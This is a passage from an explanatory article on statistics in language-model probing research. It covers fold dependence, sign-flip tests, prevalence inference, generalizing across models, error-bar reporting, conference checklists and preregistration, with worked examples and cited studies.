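The same reasoning applies to corpora. In *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked whether counts of words in psychological categories, such as negative emotion, help classify people as depressed when the classifier already has neural representations of their speech or text. They used five English and Chinese datasets with 52 to 275 participants each.

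For each dataset, they ran five-fold cross-validation ten times. They averaged the 50 results, then averaged over two types of classifier, which left one difference for each of the five datasets. Their sign-flip test used only these differences, so repeating the cross-validation could not inflate the sample size.

Adding the word counts changed the F1 score by 0.002 in one setting and −0.008 in another. Yeh and colleagues also compared the real counts with counts shuffled between participants. In the first setting, the real counts scored 0.008 higher, with a bootstrap interval from 0.005 to 0.011. The sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.063, the lowest possible with five differences. Yeh and colleagues treated an interval that excludes zero as confirmation only if the sign-flip test, corrected for multiple testing, supported it. A bootstrap of only five values also has the weakness described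 above.

None of Yeh and colleagues' eight main comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. No result could have been, as they acknowledge when they describe the test as a check on the consistency of direction. The lack of significance is therefore no evidence that the word counts are useless. The small size of the differences is more informative. When they applied the same shuffling to a neural text representation, the difference was 0.082, about ten times as large.

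Even the five datasets are not a random sample of corpora. Two of them come from the same series of virtual interviews, and Yeh and colleagues explicitly decline to draw conclusions about a wider population. They could have gained statistical power by testing each dataset separately, with participants as the unit of analysis, but each result would then have applied only to new participants in that one setting.

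### Does a significant average mean a typical effect?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether language models of some kind generally encode a property. They train a separate probe on each of ten models and use a t-test to compare the ten accuracies with chance. Brain researchers long used the same test on people, training a classifier on each participant's brain scans and testing whether the average accuracy exceeded 50%. In *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015) argued that a significant result supports a much weaker conclusion than that the property is generally encoded in the population.

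True accuracy cannot be below chance, which is 50% here, because a brain region cannot contain a negative amount of information, although an estimate can fall below 50% through bad luck. The average true accuracy in the population can therefore be exactly 50% only if every person's is 50%. This means the null hypothesis is that the information is absent in every person, and rejecting it shows only that some people have it. If a fifth of the population had a true accuracy of 70% and the rest 50%, the average would be 54%, and a large enough sample would find it significantly above 50%.

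In their simulations, the t-test was also more likely to be significant when brain responses differed more between people, even if the average response was zero. The classifier detects a difference in either direction, so opposite responses add up instead of canceling.

Allefeld and colleagues recommend testing the prevalence, the share γ of the population that has the effect. One method looks at the lowest accuracy among N participants. Let p be the probability that a participant without the effect would score at least this high. A participant with the effect does so with a probability of at most 1, so the probability that all N participants do is at most

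[(1 − γ)p + γ]ᴺ.

The test rejects every value of γ for which this is 0.05 or less. Even if p is practically zero, it cannot reject values above 0.05^(1/N). The strongest possible claims are:

| Participants or models | Highest possible lower limit for the prevalence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |

Five is thus the smallest number that can show an effect in the majority, and only if the largest of the five p-values is below about 0.098. The method can still be more sensitive than the t-test. In data from 12 participants, it found some evidence of information in 27% of the brain locations, compared with 14% for the t-test.

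The argument applies directly to language models when the comparison is with chance, but it matters less in that case. The experiments with random networks showed that a probe can beat chance on almost any network, so the prevalence may be near 100% and we would learn little from it.

This does not apply to comparisons with a strong baseline. A probe's true accuracy can be lower than that of a lookup table, or lower in a trained network than in a random one, so the true advantage can be negative. A t-test across models then tests the average advantage as usual. Allefeld and colleagues make a similar exception for classifiers trained on one pair of conditions and tested on another, which corresponds to testing whether a probe transfers between grammatical phenomena. They also note that flawed cross-validation can push accuracy systematically below chance, as it did in Yen's paired passages.

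A more basic difficulty is that nobody draws language models at random from a population, as a study might draw its participants. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the available models reflect commercial and research interests and are not a representative sample of possible models. Many also share training text or descend from the same base model. Ten models from two developers may therefore provide little more evidence about a third developer's model than two models would. Repeated pretraining runs with different random starts do form a random sample, but only from the population of runs of one recipe.

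### Which part of the finding generalizes

A finding may extend to other models only in part. Trott studied attention heads that focus on the preceding token in nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of small language models. In nearly all cases, the heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps. Their location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

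Trott measured where attention goes rather than what a probe can decode, but the result is a reason to be cautious about claims such as "layer 12 encodes part of speech". The layer number may be specific to one run even if every run encodes part of speech in some layer. A claim about each model's best layer would be easier to generalize, as long as the researcher chooses that layer without using the test data.

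The direction of a probe's weights may also be less reproducible than its accuracy. Researchers often interpret this direction as the model's representation of a concept, or add it to the activations to change the model's behavior. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, tested whether different topics lead to the same direction. They used pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They randomly split 15 topics into two groups, computed the average difference between pleased and annoyed activations in each, and measured the cosine similarity of the two directions (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated). They averaged the similarity over 100 such splits.

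In four language models, the average similarity using the last token's activation was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Probes still predicted the sentiment better than chance. For example, the probe for Yoruba in the smallest Gemma 4 model was 62.5% accurate, although the similarity was 0.101. The weights of logistic probes were less stable than the average differences in all 23 combinations that Said and colleagues could compare.

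Accuracy and stability can diverge because activations have so many dimensions. Each estimated direction is the true one plus random error, and small errors in thousands of dimensions can add up to more than the signal. A probe can still classify correctly if enough of its direction points the right way. If errors are independent between topics, two directions that each come from n times as many topics should have a similarity of

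nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the original similarity. Starting from 0.101 with seven or eight topics per group, each group would need roughly 270 topics to reach 0.8. Said and colleagues use a version of this formula but caution that its assumptions may not hold for activations.

High similarity can also be misleading. In one Yoruba analysis, the two directions had a similarity of 0.943, but the sentiment direction was almost the same as a direction for sentence length. The three languages ranked in the same order in all 77 complete comparisons based on the last token, but these comparisons reused the same topics and covered only four models. Said and colleagues stress that any claim about languages in general has a sample size of three.

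### Intervals that cover different things

Two error bars in the same graph can describe different kinds of repetition. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each type of probe from 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. They compared these probes with language models prompted to do the same job, and with a combination in which the probe passes uncertain cases to a language model. An appendix states what each 95% interval means:

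| Classifier | What the interval covers |
|---|---|
| Probe | Training another 100 seeds and choosing the best |
| Prompted language model | Testing on other prompts of the same kinds |
| Combination | Seeds for the probe, test prompts for the language model |

The probe intervals do not account for the choice of test prompts. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe beat an ordinary attention-based probe in more than 99.6% of bootstrap samples, but every sample used the same test prompts. The result shows that the ranking does not depend on lucky seeds, but not whether it would hold for new prompts. The interval for the combined probe and language model provides little evidence about new prompts either, because the language model handles only about 8% of cases and its uncertainty receives a correspondingly small weight.

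Kramár and colleagues report that seeds caused more variation than the finite test set, so their intervals probably include the larger source of variation. For a logistic probe, the test set would cause more variation. Seeds hardly affect such a probe, so an interval over seeds would have almost no width, however few sentences the study used. Readers couldn't tell from a caption with only "95% confidence interval" which source of variation the interval includes.

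### When one named model is enough

Many research questions don't require a sample of models. A company that monitors its own model with a probe needs to know how the probe performs on that model, and results from 25 sister models would help little. The inference should cover new users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from training. When the company replaces the model, it has to train and test the probe again.

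One model is also enough to refute a general claim or to show that something is possible. For example, one network trained only on text that clearly encodes the locations of cities disproves the claim that no such network can. The researcher still needs enough cities to rule out chance and a baseline to rule out simpler explanations.

Trott calls research that describes an individual case idiographic and research that seeks general laws nomothetic. He considers most interpretability research nomothetic in its aims, though a study of one model can be a legitimate contribution to it. The claim has to match the sample. A sample of 200 sentences can support a claim limited to "this release of Pythia-410M, on English news text", but the claim that "language models encode part of speech" also needs evidence from other corpora, training runs and model families.

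## When should a paper claim significance, and when report consistency across folds?

A researcher who limits the claim to one corpus and one language model must still decide how to word it. They can call the probe's advantage statistically significant, give its size with an interval, or report only that the probe was more accurate in every fold. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers disagree about which should be the norm.

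### Tests, intervals or plain description

Advocates of formal tests point out how easily people find patterns in noise and then explain them. Mayo (2025) argues in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* that a claim is unwarranted if the researcher has done little or nothing to find its flaws. In one example, a model labels someone a high risk for a loan or a crime. A developer who searches through enough personal characteristics will find some that correlate significantly with the label and can present them as the reason for it, even if the model assigned the label by chance.

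Researchers who probe for many properties have similar freedom. Suppose a probe has no true advantage on any of 20 unrelated properties. If the folds were independent, its chance of winning all five folds on at least one property would be 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%. If the fold scores had a correlation of 0.2, the chance would be about 80%. Choosing a test in advance and correcting it for 20 comparisons limits this risk. In 2019 an editorial in a statistics journal recommended abandoning the phrase "statistically significant", but a task force of the American Statistical Association (2021) replied that significance tests, properly applied and interpreted, remain important tools.

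The main objection to tests is that they address only sampling error. A commenter on Jessica Hullman's 2025 blog post *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* argued that systematic error is typically larger, so precise estimates of sampling error only confuse readers. In the earlier probing example, leakage raised accuracy by 6 points, far more than the standard error, and no test on the results would have revealed it. But sampling error remains after the researcher corrects the split, so the objection is a reason to correct the split before testing, not to skip the test.

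Others prefer intervals because "significant" can describe an advantage of 1 point or 20. In the invented study, the interval based on sentences runs from 0.9 to 4.3 points, so readers can see that the advantage might be too small to matter. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* recommends 95% intervals as error bars because developers who plot error bars mostly plot standard errors. A bar of one standard error in each direction contains the true value only about 68% of the time, even under ideal conditions.

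But an interval needs the same assumptions as a test. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) notes that researchers often justify intervals from non-random samples by saying that assumptions are never exactly true. This doesn't explain what readers are supposed to have confidence in. Greenland and Rafi (2019), in *To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Descriptions of Statistics*, suggest reading p-values and intervals as measures of how compatible the data are with all the assumptions together. A small p-value for the probe would then mean that the data fit poorly with the combination of no advantage, independent sentences, sound labels and no leakage, but it would not show which of these is false.

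If a test's assumptions are clearly false, a plain description is better than a p-value. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* gives the example of a surveyor, whose customers need a boundary line and not a confidence band. *Would you agree if N is three?* applies similar reasoning to brain recordings from monkeys, where studies often have only two or three animals. If researchers cannot add animals, they can draw conclusions only about the animals they studied, and one animal is enough for that. Likewise, a probing study of one language model can support conclusions only about that model. *For a proper use of frequentist inferential statistics in public health* summarizes advice by Amrhein, Trafimow and Greenland to describe what one observed and wait for other evidence.

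But few papers stop at describing their results. Hullman observes that machine-learning papers usually present a new method as superior in general, not just in the few settings tested, and asks what could keep claims in line with the evidence without better reporting of uncertainty. A sentence such as "the probe won in every fold" can encourage readers to generalize without indicating how far they can. Reporting consistency across folds is therefore a safe alternative to claiming significance only if the paper's conclusions are descriptive too.

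These arguments apply to different data. With 200 separately sampled sentences and saved predictions, there is little reason not to report a confidence interval and a test. If the sentences come from only three articles, a p-value for articles in general would be based on a sample of three, so it is better to describe the results without one.

### What it means to win every fold

If the probe won in all five folds, its average advantage does not depend on one unusual fold. In the invented study, the average advantage is 2.6 points, and it stays between 2.25 and 3.0 whichever fold the researcher leaves out. Advantages of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 13 points also average 2.6, but that average falls to 0 without the last fold.

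A win in a single fold can still be fragile. In fold 3, the probe leads by 8 tokens out of 800, or 1 point, and one 20-token sentence could account for all 8. The probe's advantage has a standard deviation of 12 points between sentences, so its standard error in a fold of 40 sentences is 12/√40, or 1.9 points, which is almost twice the lead in fold 3.

Whether a probe wins every fold also depends on the number and size of the folds. The following chances assume independent folds and normally distributed errors:

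| Sentences | Folds | True advantage (points) | Chance of winning every fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 0 | 3% |
| 200 | 5 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 200 | 10 | 2.6 | 16% |
| 20,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 98% |

A probe with a real advantage of 2.6 points would thus lose at least one of five folds in about a third of studies. Requiring a win in every fold would discard many real effects, especially with ten folds. But in a very large dataset, a probe can win every fold with an advantage too small to be interesting. A paper should therefore report the size of the advantage in each fold as well as the number of wins.

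Agreement across folds cannot rule out an error that affects all of them. If the researcher splits each sentence's tokens across folds, the leak inflates accuracy in every fold. A confound, such as the word counts in an earlier example, can also affect every fold. If a newspaper's house style makes nouns unusually easy to recognize, every random fifth of its sentences will share that style, so the probe could come out ahead in all five folds and still fail on another newspaper.

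Folds are less independent of one another than participants in an experiment. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* recommends analyzing each participant separately, because each one provides an independent replication. If five participants all show an effect, the researcher has replicated it four times. Five folds, however, come from the same corpus and language model, and their probes share training data. Five separately collected corpora, or five pretraining runs, would be closer to five participants.

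### Why 1/32 is not the p-value

For five wins, the one-sided sign-flip test gives a p-value of 1/32, or about 3%, but this is valid only if the folds are independent. Positive correlation between folds makes five wins more likely by chance. Suppose each fold's advantage is the sum of a shift shared by all folds and its own noise term, with the shift and noise terms drawn independently from the same normal distribution around zero. Any two folds then have a correlation of 0.5. The probe wins every fold if all five noise terms are greater than minus the shift. Minus the shift has the same distribution as the noise terms, so it is the lowest of these six numbers with a probability of 1/6. The probe therefore wins all five folds in about 17% of studies with no effect, compared with 3% if the folds were independent.

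With a weaker positive correlation, the probability lies between these two values, and with a negative correlation it is below 1/32. A single cross-validation run cannot show which case applies.

A small spread between folds does not prove that the estimate is precise, because a shift shared by all folds leaves the spread unchanged. An unusually small spread can even be a sign of a problem with the folds. In the invented study, the variation between sentences implies that the fold advantages should have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The observed value is 1.19, and a value this low would occur by chance in about 19% of studies. A standard deviation of 0.3 points or less would occur by chance in only about one study in 800. A researcher who found such a value should check whether several folds contain copies of the same sentences, or whether a stratified split evened out the differences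 between folds.

### A procedure for deciding

Before using this procedure, the researcher should remove any known leak or confound.

1. Name the population and the unit of analysis. If the population is English news sentences, the unit is the sentence, provided the researcher sampled sentences separately. If they came from a few articles, the unit is the article.
2. Check that the study sampled enough independent units. With fewer than five, go straight to step 5. With more, check that they give enough power to detect the smallest advantage that would matter, and that the test can produce a p-value below the chosen threshold.
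3. Fix the comparison before seeing the test results. This includes the property, layer, baseline, accuracy measure, split and test. If the researcher chose any of these later, the test has to include the choice, as the maximum-statistic test does for layers, or use new data.
4. Use a test that matches the dependence. It should keep sentences or articles whole, and if the claim is about the probing procedure rather than particular trained probes, it should allow for retraining.
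5. If any of these conditions fails, report descriptive consistency: the advantage in each fold, the mean, and what the folds have in common, without a p-value.

Even Recht (2025), a computer scientist who criticizes statistical requirements in machine learning, gives a reason for step 3. *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics* treats statistical tests as rules that people set before collecting data to govern later decisions, with clinical trials as the main example. Recht argues that this view avoids disputes about what a p-value means. On this account, a test that the researcher picks after seeing the results no longer serves its purpose.

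Searching the data is not always a problem. Mayo gives the example of searching a DNA database for a match with a criminal, where the search improves the inference because the crime is known to have happened and the matching procedure is reliable. Likewise, if a researcher already knows that a model encodes a property and wants to find the layer where it is easiest to decode, trying every layer is reasonable. The chosen layer's accuracy still has to be measured on data that was not used to choose it.

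### Three ways to report the invented study

Suppose the researcher sampled the 200 sentences separately, grouped the folds by sentence, and chose layer 12 and the lookup table as a baseline before testing. The paper could then say:

> Our five cross-validated layer-12 probes labelled tokens in English news sentences significantly more accurately than a lookup table did, by 2.6 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.3; paired t-test on 200 sentences, p = 0.002).

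This sentence names the population, the comparison, the unit and the test, and limits its claim to the five trained probes. A claim about the probing procedure would need the corrected t-test on 25 random splits described earlier, or another method that accounts for retraining. The toolkit paper *NLPStatTest* (2020) recommends also reporting the significance level set in advance and the statistical power.

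If the researcher had instead picked layer 12 because it had the highest test accuracy, or had taken all the sentences from three articles, a descriptive report would be appropriate:

> The layer-12 probe was more accurate than the lookup table in all five folds, by 2.0, 3.5, 1.0, 4.0 and 2.5 points. We report no p-value because the folds share training sentences and come from one newspaper.

The same wording is also appropriate when a researcher has kept only the fold averages. The corrected t-test can add an approximate p-value, but that p-value is a weak basis for calling the result "significant".

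An overclaim might read:

> The probe significantly outperformed the baseline in all five folds (p = 0.03), proving that language models encode part of speech.

The p-value is 1/32 if we treat the folds as independent and ignore the possibility of the baseline winning. The wording also suggests that the advantage was significant in each fold. With a standard error of 1.9 points per fold, only the 4.0-point advantage would have a p-value below 0.05, and it would not survive correction for five tests. The conclusion also generalizes from one model to language models as a whole. Even for that one model, the probe may have beaten the lookup table by using similarities between words rather than part of speech.

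### What the conference checklists require

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist with every paper. According to the blog post *standard error of what now* (Recht, 2025), the only item on statistics in the 2021 version was whether authors reported error bars, for example across random seeds. NeurIPS first mentioned statistical significance in 2023 and added detailed instructions in 2024.

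Under the 2026 NeurIPS checklist, authors should answer "yes" if error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests accompany at least the experiments behind their main claims. They should state which source of variation the error bars cover, such as the data split or the random initialization, how they were calculated and under what assumptions, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as the amount of computation required, which NeurIPS has accepted since its first checklist.

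These rules make error bars easier to interpret, but they do not require authors to report the number of independent units. Authors could divide the standard deviation of five fold scores by √5, describe the calculation accurately and answer "yes", even though the resulting standard error may be much too small. The *Reproducibility Checklist* of AAAI, another large AI conference, is stricter in one way, because authors must state whether they judged improvements with appropriate statistical tests. Its example is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which cannot reach two-sided significance at the 5% level with five folds.

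A paper can demonstrate that something is possible without an error bar. Recht, who considers the statistical part of the NeurIPS checklist pointless, argues that readers can look at the answers if a test set has only 15 questions, and that a machine that solves even one very hard problem is interesting. His argument does not cover a probe that leads by 104 tokens out of 4,000, because nobody can tell by reading the predictions whether that lead would recur on new sentences.

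In a reply, *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, the statistician Gelman (2025) agrees that the checklist is absurdly detailed and objects to its focus on significance and error bars. But Gelman adds that a bad checklist does not make statistics a set of arbitrary rules.

Answers to the 2026 checklist can provide very little information. For example, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, gave a language model tools for searching a database of activations and building linear probes, and compared this system with two methods that require training. They answered "no" to the question about error bars, explaining that all error bars were much smaller than the effects and that all effects were statistically significant.

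The effects may well be significant, but the explanation does not specify a test, a unit or a source of variation. Error bars that look small can also mislead. If two methods each have a bar of one standard error and their errors are independent, the difference must be at least about 2.8 times the length of a bar to be significant at the 5% level. The number of units also matters. In one experiment, the new system's AUC for detecting concepts was 0.10 higher than a competitor's on hard negatives (texts close to a concept's topic that avoid the concept itself), but the benchmark has only two to eight such texts per concept.

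Checklists for interpretability research could have the same weakness. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) note that the field has no standard way to audit experiments. They propose that researchers develop shared guidelines, including tests on random baselines and reports of negative cases, but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor.

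### How often papers report tests

No one seems to have audited how often probing papers report significance tests or intervals. The closest work is *Position* (2026), which examined how ten interpretability papers, two of them on probing, disclosed the assumptions behind their causal claims. It did not assess their statistical tests.

Audits of neighboring fields found that papers often lacked significance tests. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) searched the 194 papers accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2017 and found the phrase "confidence interval" in 11 and terms for hypothesis tests in 11 others. These counts may overstate how many papers used the methods, because a paper can mention a method without applying it.

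*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reviewed 97 experiments in which people judged model output, all from a 2019 language-processing conference. It found significance tests for only 24% of them and a single power analysis. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) reviewed 769 machine translation papers and found that the share with significance tests peaked at 65% in 2011.

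More significance tests would not help much if researchers misread the results. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) surveyed 55 language-processing researchers. 86% expressed fair to complete confidence in interpreting p-values, but only a small percentage correctly answered a basic question about what a p-value means.

These audits mostly concern papers from before 2020 and experiments of other kinds, so they do not provide an estimate for probing papers today.

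### Fixing the analysis in advance

Some recent studies separate the results they planned to test from those they only describe. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured how much private text an attacker can reconstruct from the data that two computers exchange while training a model together. Before the study, they chose one main comparison and required the lower end of its 95% interval to be above 2 percentage points. The result was 3.17 points, with an interval from 2.72 to 3.64. They tested 47 further comparisons with a Bonferroni correction.

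They labelled everything else descriptive, including their most striking result. The attacker perfectly reconstructed 37.77% of documents with the additional signal and 13.71% without it. The label means only that they had planned no test for this difference, not that such a large difference is doubtful.

Setting the threshold for a probe's advantage above zero helps separate a detectable advantage from one large enough to matter. If the researcher in the invented study had required an advantage of at least 1 point, the result would have failed despite its p-value of 0.002, because the interval ran from 0.9 to 4.3 points.

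Yeh and colleagues made a similar separation in their study of depression and word counts. They specified eight main comparisons in advance and treated four comparisons from a later analysis as a separate group. They also described how depressed participants' language differed between the five datasets, but did not use these differences as evidence that word counts improve classification.

A preregistered study goes further by recording the whole plan before the main analysis. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) preregistered a test of whether reasonable analysts would reach the same conclusion about how GPT-2 small, an early language model, identifies the indirect object of a sentence. The study examined circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly produce a particular behavior. Mahale combined seven analytic choices in every permissible way, which gave 15,840 analyses that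 could run, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed program translated each circuit into a short statement about how the model works.

Mahale set the thresholds in advance and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes. A log recorded every deviation from the plan, with its date and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time, far above the 20% threshold. The two most common statements contradicted each other, since one attributed the behavior to early layers and the other to late layers.

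Mahale computed no p-value across the thousands of analyses because they were a designed grid, not an independent sample. The intervals apply only to this grid. Cross-validation folds are likewise a split the researcher designs.

A preregistered comparison can still be a poor one. Mahale preregistered a comparison between real circuits and random circuits of the same sizes. With all sizes combined, the statements from the real circuits changed more often (73%) than those from the random ones (68%). But very large random circuits always led to the same statement. Comparing only circuits of equal size reversed the result, to 27% for real circuits and 42% for random ones. Mahale reported the difference found by the planned comparison, but explained why readers should not rely on its direction.

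Gelman values preregistration for its benefits to the science rather than to the p-values, but he would not require it. For a probing study, a dated file listing the choices in step 3 of the procedure would take little effort and provide much of the benefit.

### Reporting stability under resampling

When a finding is not a single number, a researcher can report how often it recurs in resampled data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, propose this for circuits. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from each set of examples, repeated the whole search for a circuit on each sample, and measured the overlap between each pair of circuits with the Jaccard index. The index is the number of connections the two circuits share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 15 have an index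 of 15/25, or 0.6.

Across three language models and three tasks, the average index was 0.561. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8 with at least 100 resamples, and otherwise adding a caveat about its reliability. At an index of 0.8, two circuits of 20 connections each share about 18. They describe the threshold as tentative.

Researchers could report similar figures for probes by resampling whole sentences, retraining the probe at every layer, and stating how often layer 12 comes out best or how similar the probe's weights remain. These figures would support a claim about the location or direction of a representation better than scores from five folds. They would still describe only one corpus, because every resample comes from the same 200 sentences and any confound in them would recur each time.
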